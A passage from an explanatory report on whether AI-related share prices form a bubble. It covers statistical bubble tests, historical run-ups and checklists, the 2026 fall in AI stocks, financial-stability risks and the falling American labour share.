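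Changing volatility can also produce false signals of a bubble. Suppose a share usually moves 1% a day, but moves 3% a day for six months after surprising news. A chance run of gains in those months can push the price up as steeply as a bubble would, so thresholds that assume constant volatility become too easy to pass. Sarkar and Wells (2026), in *Is There an AI Bubble?*, recalculated the thresholds from simulated prices whose volatility changes over time. They also set a separate threshold for the end of a spell, and counted a spell only if the signal lasted for two months.

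They compared their method with an earlier test that Phillips, Yangru Wu and Yu published in 2011. For 2022 to 2026, the older test signalled a bubble in 11 of 12 large technology and chip companies. The new one signalled a bubble in six: Nvidia, Alphabet, Broadcom, Palantir, the memory-chip maker Micron and TSMC, which manufactures Nvidia's chips. For 2018 to 2020, the older test signalled a bubble in 10 of 11 companies, and the new one only in Tesla. These are the clearest spells:

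| Share | Explosive spell |
|---|---|
| Tesla | June 2020 to March 2021 |
| Nvidia | January to August 2024 |
| TSMC | From September 2025, still under way in early 2026 |
| Alphabet | From October 2025, still under way in early 2026 |
| Micron | From October 2025, still under way in early 2026 |

They also give wider dates for Nvidia, November 2023 to September 2024. They found no spell in the Nasdaq as a whole between 2020 and 2026, in agreement with Chen and colleagues.

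The dates make these findings look firmer than they are. About 10% of simulated prices with no bubble pass the threshold that Sarkar and Wells use, so one or two of twelve shares should pass it by chance. Six is more than chance would normally produce, but the twelve were among the most valuable technology and AI companies in March 2026, and a company usually gets onto such a list because its shares have soared. Sarkar and Wells also calculated a range of plausible values for b for each share, and only Micron's was entirely above zero. Most of the other ranges included zero, so those prices could have been random walks.

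Sarkar and Wells take the match between their dates and company news as evidence that the method works. Nvidia's spell began after surprisingly good results in November 2023 and ended after its August 2024 results, when analysts began raising their forecasts more slowly. But the match could also mean that there was no bubble. If the price sped up and slowed down with profit forecasts, the fundamental value may have done the same. Nvidia's market value also rose after the spell ended, from about $3 trillion at the end of August 2024 to more than $5 trillion in early November 2026.

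The methods also give different dates for the dot-com boom. Sarkar and Wells date its start to April 1995, four and a half years before the main spell that Chen and colleagues found. An investor who sold on the April 1995 signal would have sold with the Nasdaq below 900, and the index never fell back to that level, even at the bottom of the crash.

### Can a real technology set off a false alarm?

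The test assumes that a price without a bubble behaves like a random walk. Chen and colleagues argue that this assumption fails when a major new technology arrives.

A simpler example than their model shows why. Suppose the ordinary part of a company's business is worth 100 and grows 3% a year, and investors also expect a new technology to bring in a single payout of 200 in twenty years. At a required return of 8%, that payout is worth 43 today, 93 in ten years and 136 in fifteen. Its value grows 8% a year as the date gets closer, which is also how fast a rational bubble must grow. The share price therefore rises faster over time, by 4.5% in the first year and 5.6% in the twentieth. When the company makes the payout, the price falls by more than half, from 381 to 181. On a chart this looks like a bubble bursting, but shareholders have received the 200 in cash and nobody overpaid.

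Chen and colleagues ran simulations without a bubble, in which dividends grow faster for some years while a technology spreads and then return to their usual growth. At the 5% level, the test should falsely detect a bubble in about 5% of these simulations. It did so in 93% when applied to prices with the steady trend removed, and in 100% when applied to the ratio of price to dividends. In another version, where investors learn about the technology as they go, the rate was 29%, still far above 5%.

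When Chen and colleagues subtracted the technology's effect before running the test, false alarms fell to the intended rate or below. They could do this perfectly only because they had created the effect themselves. For real share prices they had to estimate it, using three measures:

- the number of patents granted
- investment in information technology (IT)
- total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain

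They fitted a formula linking these measures to the Nasdaq, using data from a calm period. They then used the formula to predict the index during the boom and ran the test on the gap between the actual and predicted index.

For the dot-com boom, they fitted the formula to 1975–1990. The predicted index kept up with the actual one until about 1997, when the actual index pulled away. One explosive spell remained, from December 1999 to March 2000, and it was significant only at the 10% level. It disappeared when they fitted the formula to 1975–1988 or 1975–1992, so this method gives rather fragile evidence of a dot-com bubble.

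To test the AI boom, they fitted the formula to data from 2006–2019 and found no explosive spell from 2020 to 2025. The statistic was −0.275, well below the 10% threshold of 1.81, and none of 121 alternative fitting periods produced a signal. A version with nine measures instead of three produced a signal at the 10% level, which they attribute to noise.

Chen and colleagues also adjusted individual companies' share prices for revenue and research spending. The signals for Microsoft, Alphabet and Nvidia disappeared, while Tesla's remained. Apple's appeared only after the adjustment, perhaps because the formula fitted Apple poorly. The two 2026 studies differ most on Nvidia. Sarkar and Wells allowed for volatility and still found an explosive spell, whereas Chen and colleagues allowed for revenue and found none. Both results can be right if Nvidia's share price accelerated because its sales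 did.

### Why a negative result does not rule out a bubble

High share prices can cause companies to invest more and file more patents. Suppose a share has a fundamental value of 100 and a bubble adds 40 to its price. Enthusiastic investors fund more data centres, which raises the predicted price from 100 to 130. The researchers test the gap between the actual and predicted prices, which is then only 10, although the bubble is 40. If the boom raised the predicted price by 40 or more, there would be no positive gap to detect.

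Chen and colleagues acknowledge this. An explosive spell that survives the adjustment is fairly good evidence of a bubble, because the feedback can only have hidden part of it. Finding no spell means only that nothing explosive is left after removing everything the technology measures can explain. They checked whether share returns predicted later changes in the measures and found no sign of it, but this check may easily miss a slow effect, and data centres take years to plan and build.

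The paper's own figures suggest that the problem is serious for AI. In the formula for 2006–2019, a 10% rise in IT investment raises the predicted Nasdaq by about 23% if nothing else changes, compared with about 4% in the formula for 1975–1990. The later formula therefore predicts much higher share prices when companies spend more on equipment, whether or not the equipment ever earns back its cost, which is the main question in the debate. It also implies that the Nasdaq was undervalued by 17% on average between 2020 and 2025. That may be true, but it seems more likely that the formula's predictions are too high.

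The tests would also miss a high price that has stopped accelerating. A share that trades at twice its fundamental value for ten years is badly overpriced but never explosive. Chen and colleagues' data end in December 2025 and Sarkar and Wells's in early 2026, so neither study covers the last months of the rise or the fall that began in October 2026.

Eugene Fama argued that nobody can test for mispricing without a model of the right price, and his objection applies to both tests. The simple test uses a random walk as its model and the adjusted test uses three technology measures, but neither model is obviously correct.

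### What usually follows a steep rise?

Another approach is to look at what happened after similar rises in share prices, without estimating fundamental value. Greenwood and colleagues, whose 40 American cases appeared in the first section, also tested run-ups of other sizes. An industry counts if its shares rose by at least the stated amount in two years and beat the market by at least that amount. A crash is a fall of 40% or more at some point in the following two years.

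| Rise over two years | Number of cases | Share that crashed | Average return over the next two years, compared with the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 168 | 20% | +3 points |
| 75% | 77 | 36% | +1 point |
| 100% | 40 | 53% | 0 |
| 125% | 21 | 76% | −14 points |
| 150% | 15 | 80% | −10 points |

An industry picked at a random moment had a 14% chance of crashing. The odds of a crash therefore rise steeply with the size of the price rise, but average returns hardly change until the rise exceeds 100%. After rises of 100%, the 21 industries that crashed lost an average of 42% over two years and the other 19 gained 46%, so the average return across all 40 was close to zero.

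However, matching the market meant earning nothing on average in those two-year periods, while safe government bills returned about 10%. An investor who moved everything into bills would have done better than one who switched to other shares.

Timing makes these odds hard to act on. In the cases that crashed, prices rose another 30% on average before the peak. Software shares met the 100% criterion in March 1999 and gained another 59% over the next eleven months. Computer-hardware shares met it in the same month and more than doubled again. Both were well below their March 1999 prices two years later, but many people betting against them would have run out of money before prices fell.

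Rises that ended in a crash were more likely than the others to have accelerated and to have come with growing volatility, many companies issuing new shares, young companies outperforming old ones, and the whole market becoming more expensive relative to profits. Heavy trading occurred in both groups, so it did not distinguish them, and neither did sales growth in the American data. Growth in actual revenue, which optimists often cite for AI, has therefore not been a sign of safety.

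Most of the cases are not independent, and four of the 40 come from the dot-com boom. The results for rises of 125% and 150% are only marginally significant. As a check, Greenwood and colleagues studied 107 run-ups of at least 100% in other countries. Half of them crashed, but the normal chance of a crash was higher there, at 24%.

The study ends before the AI boom, and its industry categories don't fit AI well, because Nvidia counts as a chip company, Microsoft as a software company and Amazon as a retailer. Share issuance is the easiest warning sign to check. In March 1999, 48% of software companies had gone public or increased their number of shares by at least 5% within a year. Alphabet sold $12.4 billion of new shares in the third quarter of 2026, about 0.3% of its market value. On this measure, the largest AI companies look quite unlike the software industry of 1999, though smaller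 ones may resemble it.

### Two historians' checklists

In their 2020 book *Boom and Bust*, the economic historians William Quinn and John Turner compare a bubble to a fire, which needs oxygen, fuel and heat. In their *bubble triangle*, the oxygen is marketability, meaning how easily people can buy and sell the asset. The fuel is money and credit, and the heat is speculation, which means buying in order to resell at a higher price. A new technology or a government policy provides the spark.

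Brent Goldfarb and David Kirsch, in *Bubbles and Crashes* (2019), asked why some new technologies have led to bubbles and others have not. They give four factors:

- uncertainty about how the technology will make money, and for whom
- *pure-play* companies, whose fortunes depend almost entirely on the technology, so that investors can bet on it directly
- novice investors
- a story about the future that many people come to believe

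The scores below are judgements based on the evidence about each boom, not the historians' own.

| Factor | British railways, 1840s | Dot-com | Crypto | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to buy and sell | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Plentiful money and credit | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Speculation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Uncertainty | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pure-play companies or assets | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
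| Novice investors | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| A widely believed story | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

**Money and credit.** The dot-com boom gets a mixed score because internet companies raised most of their money from shareholders, while telecom companies borrowed heavily. Crypto does too, because very low interest rates helped the 2021 boom, but Bitcoin reached its 2025 peak when American short-term rates were about 4%. AI companies have borrowed record sums, but at high interest rates, and they still fund most of their spending with money from customers.

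**Speculation.** Some people surely bought AI shares only to resell them, and the explosive spells in single shares are consistent with that. But shares, unlike crypto, can be valued against expected profits, and in early November 2026 share prices were not especially high by that measure. That is hard to explain if buyers in general had stopped caring about profits.

By 1845 people knew how a railway made money, but not how much traffic all the new lines together would carry. Historians disagree about whether investors could have predicted this, so half marks for uncertainty seem fair.

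Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta are not pure plays on AI because they have large older businesses, and the leading AI developers were private companies for most of the boom. But about 93% of Nvidia's revenue comes from data-centre products, and CoreWeave does little except rent out AI computing. Someone who thinks of the boom mainly as a boom in Nvidia's shares would answer yes.

**Novice investors.** In the railway and dot-com booms, wealthy people and institutions did more of the early buying, and small investors tended to buy late. The evidence for AI is thin. Phone apps make it easy for beginners to buy shares, and almost anyone with an index fund now owns AI shares. But index funds buy every company in proportion to its size, so they are unlikely to make AI shares rise faster than others.

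If "partly" counts as half, crypto scores 6.5 out of seven, railways and the dot-com boom score six each, and AI scores five. This ranking is weak evidence. Four of AI's seven scores are disputed, and changing all four to "yes" would give AI seven out of seven. The historians also compiled their lists knowing which episodes had ended badly, and a checklist of conditions cannot show how far prices have risen above fundamental value. The table is more useful for showing how AI differs from the other booms. Its main companies have large profits and other businesses, unlike most internet companies or any cryptocurrency.

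### Are some parts of the AI industry overpriced and others not?

A single bubble score for the whole AI industry may be misleading. Wang and Chen divide the industry into layers, from chips and cloud computing to data centres, AI developers and companies that sell applications. They conclude that AI is a real technological revolution with "localized bubble dynamics", meaning that some layers are overpriced and others are largely supported by profits.

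Chip companies' share prices have the strongest support from current profits, but Wang and Chen warn that customers may order twice as much as they need during a shortage and cancel once supplies improve, so investors who project today's sales forward could still overpay. Cloud companies have loyal business customers and plenty of cash, but they may be building partly to keep those customers, which would protect existing profits without adding new ones.

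The other layers look weaker. Data-centre developers often borrow for decades, assuming the buildings will stay busy, although the chips inside may be outdated in a few years. AI developers face competition from free models, and outsiders rarely see the terms on which private investors buy the developers' shares. Many application companies sell software that adds little to somebody else's model, and their customers can easily switch to a rival.

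This account is plausible, but it is a judgement that Wang and Chen do not support with new estimates, and the standard tests can hardly check it. An explosive-price test needs years of regular market prices, whereas a private company gets a new price only when it raises money, so the test is possible only in the layers that Wang and Chen consider sounder. Even there the results do not fully fit the account, because Sarkar and Wells found explosive spells mostly in chip shares and Alphabet. Rapid profit growth would explain those spells, as Wang and Chen would presumably argue, but nobody can test the developers for comparison.

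The main difficulty with treating some layers as safe is that the layers depend on one another. Suppose investors pay an AI developer 100 for new shares that are really worth 60, and the developer spends all of it on chips. At Nvidia's current margin, the chipmaker earns a profit of 56. At 19 times profit, its shares are worth 1,064 and look reasonably priced. If investors had paid only 60, the developer would have bought fewer chips and the chipmaker would have earned about 34, so 1,064 would be nearly 32 times profit. The chipmaker's accounts would not reveal the problem, because the profit of 56 was real.

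How much this matters depends on how many chip buyers rely on overpriced shares or loans. Hyperscalers, which have large incomes of their own, bought more than half of Nvidia's data-centre products in its latest quarter, so most of its sales would probably survive a collapse in the value of private AI companies. The other buyers include specialist AI clouds, some of which are heavily in debt. If developers and AI clouds lost their funding but chip sales held steady, that would be good evidence for Wang and Chen's view that the layers can be judged separately.

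## How do technology booms end, and what did the 2026 fall in AI shares show?

Technology booms usually end with a fall in share prices, but the damage to the rest of the economy varies greatly. The Economist's *What if the AI bubble bursts*, written in 2025, cites a study of 51 innovations between 1825 and 2000 that found bubbles around 37 of them. America's electronics bust in the 1960s hardly affected the wider economy, while the longest slump in American history followed the railway bust of the 1870s. The damage depends largely on how much companies had invested and borrowed, how long their assets lasted and who bore the losses.

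The Economist scored ten past bubbles on factors like these and ranked a potential AI bust behind only three nineteenth-century railway busts. The scoring also considered what started each boom, on the theory that bubbles do more harm when politicians inflate them. The magazine calls its scoring rough and ready, and the exercise predates most of the borrowing described earlier. In 2025 the big technology companies had little debt and American banks were financing little of the boom directly. AI would probably score worse today.

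### How much spending can disappear

Investment of all kinds in Britain rose from 5% of GDP in 1844 to 13% in 1847, according to The Economist. It then halved, and unemployment doubled. The four hyperscalers plan spending equal to about 2.3% of American GDP in 2026. Halving that would cut spending by about 1.2% of GDP. If three-fifths of the cut fell on imports, American output would fall by about 0.5%. The fall in British investment was more than ten times as large, relative to GDP.

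That counts only the builders' own spending. In its June 2026 report, the BIS worried more about the companies around them. The contractors that build data centres have weak finances and would lose orders at once. Funds that lend directly to companies had quadrupled their lending to AI and IT in five years, to about 15% of their portfolios. AI companies also disclose so little about their deals that several lenders may be relying on the same asset as security. Zhang Tao, a BIS official, said a correction could unwind faster than past banking crises (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The central bank of central banks just released its flagship annual report*).

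The BIS supports its warning with four earlier booms that all ended in recession. That is a very small sample, and it leaves out the electronics bust, which was harmless.

### Shares, houses and borrowed money

Jordà, Schularick and Taylor (2015), in *Leveraged bubbles*, offer much better evidence, covering 17 countries since 1870. They count a boom in shares or houses as a bubble if the price, after inflation, rises well above its trend and then falls by more than 15% within three years. They also separate booms in which bank lending grew faster than usual from those in which it grew more slowly. The table shows output per person after the start of a recession, compared with its level just before the recession.

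| What came before the recession | After two years | After five years |
|---|---|---|
| No bubble | +0.8% | +6.1% |
| Share bubble, slow credit growth | −1.4% | +4.8% |
| Share bubble, fast credit growth | −1.1% | +2.5% |
| Housing bubble, slow credit growth | −0.5% | +4.2% |
| Housing bubble, fast credit growth | −4.6% | −1.9% |

Share bubbles did much less harm than housing bubbles with fast credit growth, after which people were still poorer five years later. When Jordà and colleagues looked only at the period after the Second World War and allowed for other economic conditions, the extra harm from a share bubble after five years shrank to between 0.8 and 1.5 percentage points, too little to distinguish from zero. In the same period, financial crises accompanied 7 of the 37 recessions that followed a bubble in shares alone, and 11 of the 18 that followed bubbles in both shares and houses.

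This is fairly reassuring about AI, with two reservations. The study looks only at recessions, so it measures how severe they are after a bubble, not how often bubbles cause them. It also measures credit by bank lending, but AI companies have borrowed mainly through bonds and private-credit funds. The same method could therefore wrongly classify the AI boom as one with slow credit growth.

AI debt is still modest compared with the debt of the last housing boom. AI's public debt of about $1.1 trillion is roughly 3.4% of American GDP. Subprime mortgages, the risky home loans behind the 2008 crisis, came to 10.9% of GDP in 2006.

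### Who would lose the money

The subprime figure comes from Cera, Dieckelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Stress in global private credit markets*, a European Central Bank (ECB) study of what a severe shock would do to lenders in the euro area. They built up the shock in three steps:

1. One in ten private-credit borrowers defaults and lenders lose half of each loan. Among software companies, three in ten default and lenders lose 80%.
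2. Software companies that borrowed through other risky loans and bonds default at the same high rate.
3. Share prices fall 30% and risky corporate bonds lose 25%.

Banks lose at most 1.3% of their equity, because other investors take the first losses on most of the banks' lending. Pension funds lose 5% to 6% of their total assets and insurers about 4%, according to Asiae's *ECB*, a South Korean news summary.

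The pension funds' loss comes mainly from the assumed fall in share prices, and almost none of it comes from private credit. Private credit makes up 1.4% of their assets, so even if every loan had gone to a software company, they would lose 24% of that 1.4%, or about 0.3% of their assets. The exercise therefore shows who would suffer from a stock-market crash but does not estimate how likely one is.

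Pension funds can usually wait for prices to recover, because savers cannot all withdraw their money at once, as Jay Cooke's depositors did in 1873. But some newer private-credit funds let investors withdraw money every few months. Since the start of 2026, investors in American funds of this kind have asked for large sums back, and some funds have limited withdrawals.

The first two steps describe what happens if AI succeeds and takes customers from the software companies, which then default on their loans. If AI disappointed, lenders to those companies would be safer, but lenders to data centres would be in trouble. A pension fund with both kinds of loan has some protection, though a fall in the whole stock market would hurt it either way.

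### Track, fibre and chips

The Economist estimates that the average American technology company's assets last nine years, compared with 15 for telecom assets in the 1990s. Suppose a company spends 100 on a data centre, 25 of it on buildings that last 20 years and 75 on equipment that lasts six, and that both lose value evenly. Five years later, the buildings are worth about 19 and the equipment about 12. If the company had spent the 100 on telecom assets with a 15-year life, they would be worth 67, and a railway cutting or tunnel would be worth nearly its full cost.

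Waiting for demand to catch up, as the owners of British railways and American fibre did, is therefore a poor strategy for owners of AI chips. Trained models and research last longer in principle, because copying them costs almost nothing, but new models soon replace them.

The short life of AI chips would have one advantage after a bust. Surplus fibre stayed in the ground and depressed orders for new cable for years, whereas surplus chips would wear out or become obsolete. If people kept using as much AI as before, companies would soon have to start buying chips again.

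### From 6 October to 4 December 2026

The Nasdaq Composite and the S&P 500 both closed at record highs on 6 October 2026, with the Nasdaq at 27,599.79. But fewer companies were taking part in the rise by then. On the Nasdaq that day, 182 shares hit their lowest price in a year and only 61 hit their highest, according to The Straits Times' *S&P 500, Nasdaq reach record closing highs as focus pivots to earnings* (2026).

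| Date | Event | Nasdaq that day | Nasdaq compared with 6 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 November | Two days after the midterm elections | −5.5% | nearly −12% |
| 20 November | Anthropic's first full day of trading | −5.3% | −17.9% |
| 27 November | End of a week of recovery | +2.3% | −12.6% |
| 4 December | News of OpenAI's weak revenue | −2.4% | −12.4% |

The Nasdaq had already lost about 7% before 5 November. The wider market had just had its best rally after a midterm election in 44 years, but it lasted one day (Gioino, 2026, *Wall Street’s best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day*). On 5 November, Nvidia fell 9%, its rival AMD fell 17%, and the Nasdaq's 100 largest non-financial companies lost $2.5 trillion in value, according to *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (The Straits Times, 2026).

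Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November at $83 each, in the largest share sale ever. They reached $115.10 soon after trading opened and closed the next day at $88.91, 23% below that peak. These prices come from *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (Bomey, 2026). Nvidia fell 14% on 20 November, which took its loss since 6 October to 47.5%. Its market value had dropped from nearly $6 trillion to a little over $3 trillion, about 12 times its annual profit at the latest quarter's rate.

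Prices recovered the following week, although Anthropic's shares briefly dropped below $83. Reuters' *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week* (2026) reported that the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq were still heading for their worst November since 2008. On 4 December Nvidia fell another 7.8%, which erased the week's gains but not the recovery. Both indices closed within 0.3% of their 27 November levels, and the S&P 500 was 6.7% below its peak.

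### Which explanations fit the dates

**Limits on data centres.** In the midterms, voters backed pauses on building data centres and elected Democrats who might impose more. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) reported an estimate by UBS analysts that pauses could threaten about 30% of the American capacity due to open in 2028. This explanation fits the timing of the 5 November fall well, and also the pattern of losses. Chipmakers depend on new data centres, while Amazon and Alphabet, which already own many, were down only 2% to 2.5% when Reuters reported.

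The size of the fall is harder to explain this way. The share from the first section, worth 100, gets only 4% to 5% of its value from each of the next few years, so losing 30% of one year's profit would reduce a company's value by less than 2%. The loss would have to last seven or eight years to explain a 9% fall. Investors may have expected long delays or taken the vote as a sign that stricter regulation was coming.

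Interest rates cannot directly explain the fall in AI shares after 6 October, though they did make borrowing harder for the weakest companies. The Federal Reserve raised its interest rate shortly before the peak, and on 4 December investors saw a 95% chance of another rise the following week. But the ten-year government bond yield fell from at least 5.28% on 6 October (Xinhua, *U.S. stocks close higher on tech momentum*, 2026) to 5.02% by 4 December, which should have raised share prices.

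**Tighter credit** is the best explanation for the October sell-off, when CoreWeave's bonds dropped sharply. By 5 November, shares in CoreWeave and Nebius, another company that rents out AI computing, had lost at least half their value, and insurance against a CoreWeave default cost more than ever. Shares in companies that depended on new loans fell furthest, as one would expect if credit was the problem. But lenders also grow cautious when share prices fall, so the sell-off probably caused some of the tightening.

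A scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, became public on 8 November. He left the job but was back by late November. On 20 November Reuters reported that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American share markets, was examining Nvidia's accounting. On 4 December the news site Semafor reported that Nvidia would probably miss the deadline for filing its quarterly accounts.

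These troubles help to explain why Nvidia fell so much further than the market, but the Nasdaq had lost nearly 12% before any of them became public. Nvidia's loss of more than $2.5 trillion is only about 3% of the value of all American shares, while the S&P 500 was down 11.6% on 20 November. An investigation does not prove wrongdoing, but if regulators found that Nvidia had overstated its profits, its shares would be less of a bargain than they look at 12 times profit.

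**OpenAI's revenue.** The news that OpenAI's revenue was nearly 20% short of its target came on 4 December, so it can explain only that day's fall. It still matters because it concerns what customers pay for AI, while the other explanations concern building, borrowing or a single supplier. Shares in SoftBank, an early investor in OpenAI, went from a 15% gain to a 7% loss in one session in Tokyo, according to Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026).

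Some of the selling may have had little to do with news. Andrew Slimmon, a portfolio manager at Morgan Stanley, told Reuters that many short-term traders had cut back their borrowing and sold technology shares, and might have to buy them back. Such buying would explain a quick rebound even if AI companies' expected earnings had not changed.

### What a fall in prices can prove

As the first section explained, a crash does not prove that there was a bubble. By 4 December the Nasdaq had fallen by about an eighth, and small changes in what investors expect or require can cause a fall of that size. The share that was worth 200 drops to 175 if investors lower their growth forecast from 5.5% to just over 5.1%, or raise their required return from 8% to just under 8.4%. The bursting of a bubble of 25 would cause the same fall.

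The fall counts against the view that prices could only rise, and it shows that investors were very sensitive to small doubts. Several kinds of later evidence would be more useful.

One test of why prices fell is how much AI companies go on to earn. At the peak, analysts expected technology companies' third-quarter profits to be 66.5% higher than a year earlier, and Nvidia raised its revenue forecast in November. Near-term forecasts were rising while prices fell, so investors must have changed their minds about the more distant future, risk, or the resale price of their shares. If AI companies earn as much over the next few years as investors expected in October 2026, bad news about profits did not cause the fall. If they earn much less, it will remain unclear whether buyers at the peak were foolish or unlucky.

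Returns after the fall would help to show whether prices fell because investors began to require a higher return. If so, people who bought after the fall should earn more on average. They would have no such advantage if a bubble had burst or investors had lowered their growth forecasts. This test takes a long time, because a few good or bad years could easily be luck.

Bond prices can help show sooner whether only a share-price bubble has burst or whether investors also doubt that companies can pay their debts. Lenders receive fixed payments out of a company's cash, so their returns don't depend on what its shares might resell for. If only a bubble had burst, the bonds of companies that can pay their lenders out of income should barely have moved. CoreWeave's troubles point to real doubts about its ability to pay, but it is a poor test case because it depends on raising new money. The bonds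 of Microsoft or Alphabet would be a better one.

Pástor and Veronesi's theory also predicts that if AI shares fell because the whole economy now depends on AI, they will move more closely with other shares as they fall. The first signs are mixed. On 5 November the Dow Jones index of 30 large companies dropped more than 1,800 points (Compton, 2026, *Stocks plunge as Dem midterm sweep fuels AI regulatory concerns*), so losses went well beyond chipmakers. On 4 December the S&P 500 fell while more of its members rose than fell, which looks like a reaction to bad news about AI alone.

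### The first months of the dot-com crash

The first stage of the dot-com crash was about twice as deep as the 2026 fall. The Nasdaq fell 34% in five weeks, from a close of 5,049 on 10 March 2000 to 3,321 on 14 April. The largest fall between 6 October and 4 December 2026 was 17.9%, reached after more than six weeks.

The recovery in late November 2026 is weak evidence that the worst is over. The Nasdaq rose 35% in the eight weeks after its May 2000 low, reaching 4,275 in July, and many people thought the crash was over. But the index ended the year about a fifth below the May low and kept falling until October 2002.

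Nvidia's strong sales are not much of a guide either. In the quarter to October 2000, which ended more than seven months after the Nasdaq peaked, Cisco's revenue was still 66% higher than a year earlier. Its orders collapsed within months, and in the spring of 2001 it wrote off more than $2 billion of equipment and parts that it could not sell.

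## How is a falling labour share connected with rising share prices?

Even after the fall that began in October 2026, American shares were worth about twice the country's yearly output. Part of the reason may be that companies now pay workers a smaller fraction of what they produce, which can leave more for shareholders and so raise share prices even without faster growth or a bubble.

### From 66% to 53%

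The labour share of American businesses outside farming was 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Productivity and Costs*, 2026). The older figures below come from Phillips (2026), *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, except the 2000 figure, which comes from Crosby (2026), *A new low for American workers*.

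| Period | Labour share |
|---|---|
| Late 1960 (the highest) | 66.2% |
| Early 2000 | 63.9% |
| Since 2010 | mostly 54% to 57% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 53.7% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 53.0% |

Most of the fall in the labour share since 2000 had therefore happened by about 2010. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, dates the start of the decline to 2001 and thinks it sped up after the pandemic, especially over the past year, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). Barr and many news reports put the labour share at 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026. That figure predates a September revision of the national accounts, and the bureau will revise its third-quarter figure on 8 December.

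The bureau counts wages, benefits and employers' contributions as pay, and estimates how much of a self-employed person's income is pay for work. A broader measure divides employees' pay by the income of the whole economy, including rents and everything the self-employed earn. By this measure, labour's share was 49.6% in the third quarter, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026), and 2026 may become the first year since 1929 with a share below half.

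The labour share has also fallen outside the United States. In 2014 Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman reported that the labour share had fallen in 42 of the 59 countries with enough data, including China and India. The International Labour Organization estimated in 2024 that workers received 52.3% of the world's income, 1.6 percentage points less than in 2004. The American share fell much more over that time, so a worldwide cause probably cannot explain all of the American decline.

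### A smaller share of a larger total

The labour share can fall while workers earn more. If output rises from 100 to 110 and total pay from 60 to 63, workers earn 5% more, but their share falls from 60% to about 57%.

Something like this happened in the year to the third quarter of 2026. Output per hour rose 2.1%, while hourly pay, adjusted for consumer prices, rose 1.0%. Hours worked rose 0.2%, so total real pay rose about 1.2%.

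The low unemployment rate of 4.0% in November 2026 overstates the demand for workers. The number of jobs fell by 6,000 that month, and the rate came down mainly because people left the workforce, as Xinhua reported. In a February speech, *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?*, Barr (2026) described both job creation and workforce growth as close to zero over the previous year.

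Whether AI lowers the labour share depends on how readily companies switch from workers to AI as AI gets cheaper. If the price of AI falls 10% relative to wages and companies respond by using 20% more AI for each worker, their spending on AI rises 8% relative to pay, and the labour share falls. If they use only 5% more, that spending falls about 5% relative to pay, and the labour share rises. Economists measure this response with the *elasticity of substitution*, which is roughly 2 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. The labour share falls when the elasticity is above 1.

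In the model in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), wages fall only if the elasticity is higher still. Between the two thresholds, AI raises wages but lowers the labour share. In the paper's main version of the model, which falls in this range, 10% more AI capital lowers the labour share by about 1%, for instance from 60% to 59.4%.

### How two points become a sixth

Shareholders receive a much smaller part of output than workers do, so moving income from pay to profit raises profits by a larger percentage than it cuts pay. Suppose a country produces 100. Workers get 60, shareholders get 12, and the other 28 goes on taxes, interest and replacing worn-out equipment. If 2 moves from pay to profit, workers lose a thirtieth of their income, but profits rise by a sixth, from 12 to 14. If the price-earnings ratio stays at 20, the stock market's value rises from 240 to 280, even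 though the economy has not grown. This is not a bubble, because shareholders will receive the extra money.

That calculation assumes the shift lasts for ever. If investors expect workers to win the two points back, the rise is smaller. The share from the first section is worth 100, with a dividend of 5 next year, growth of 3% and a required return of 8%. The table shows how its value changes if its dividends are a sixth higher for a limited time.

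| How long investors expect the shift to last | Rise in the share price |
|---|---|
| 3 years | 2.2% |
| 5 years | 3.5% |
| 10 years | 6.3% |
| 20 years | 10.2% |
| For ever | 16.7% |

A share price can therefore fall because investors change their minds about how long high profits will last. If they had thought the shift was permanent and now expect it to end in five years, the price drops 11%, from 116.7 to 103.5, even though this year's profits are unchanged.

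Share prices can also rise before the labour share falls. If investors expect two percentage points of income to move from labour to profit in ten years, the share price rises about 10% today. Some of the rise in AI shares may be a bet of this kind. Today's labour share cannot show whether such a bet is right, because the bet is about the labour share in the 2030s.

A fall in the labour share does not always help shareholders. If the share falls by two percentage points and all of that becomes pre-tax profit, shareholders might gain about 1.6 points after tax. If the two points are instead spent on replacing worn-out equipment, shareholders gain nothing. This matters for AI because chips wear out or become obsolete quickly. A company that replaces staff costing 10 a year with chips costing 9 a year cuts its pay bill by 10 but raises its profit by only 1.

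A constant price-earnings ratio can also understate the effect. The company in the example earns 10 a share, reinvests 5 and pays out 5. If its profit rises by a sixth and it still needs to reinvest only 5, it can pay out 6.67. Its share price then rises by a third, from 100 to 133, and its price-earnings ratio rises from 10 to 11.4, with no change in expected growth or the required return.

Atkeson, Heathcote and Perri (2026) argue in *A Macroeconomic Perspective on Stock Market Valuation Ratios* that a falling labour share and weak investment have together kept American share prices high relative to earnings for 25 to 30 years. Horwich reports in *From price to earnings to free cash flow* that they don't expect valuation ratios to return to their old averages, except for the ratio of free cash flow to share prices.

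The argument fits the 2010s much better than the hyperscalers of 2026, whose record investment has left them with much less free cash flow than a year ago. So far, their shareholders are not receiving the extra cash that would justify higher prices.

### How much of the market's rise came from workers?

Greenwald, Lettau and Ludvigson (2025), in *How the Wealth Was Won*, tried to measure how much this shift has contributed to rising share prices. In their model, a wealthy minority owns the shares and lives on the payouts, and everyone else lives on pay. The value of companies depends on the size of the economy, the part of its output that goes to shareholders, the interest rate on safe assets and the extra return investors want for taking risks.

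They fitted the model to data since 1952 to estimate how each of these had changed. This let them recalculate share prices with only one of them changing. The model also separates brief changes in shareholders' part of output from lasting ones, because lasting ones affect prices far more, as in the table above.

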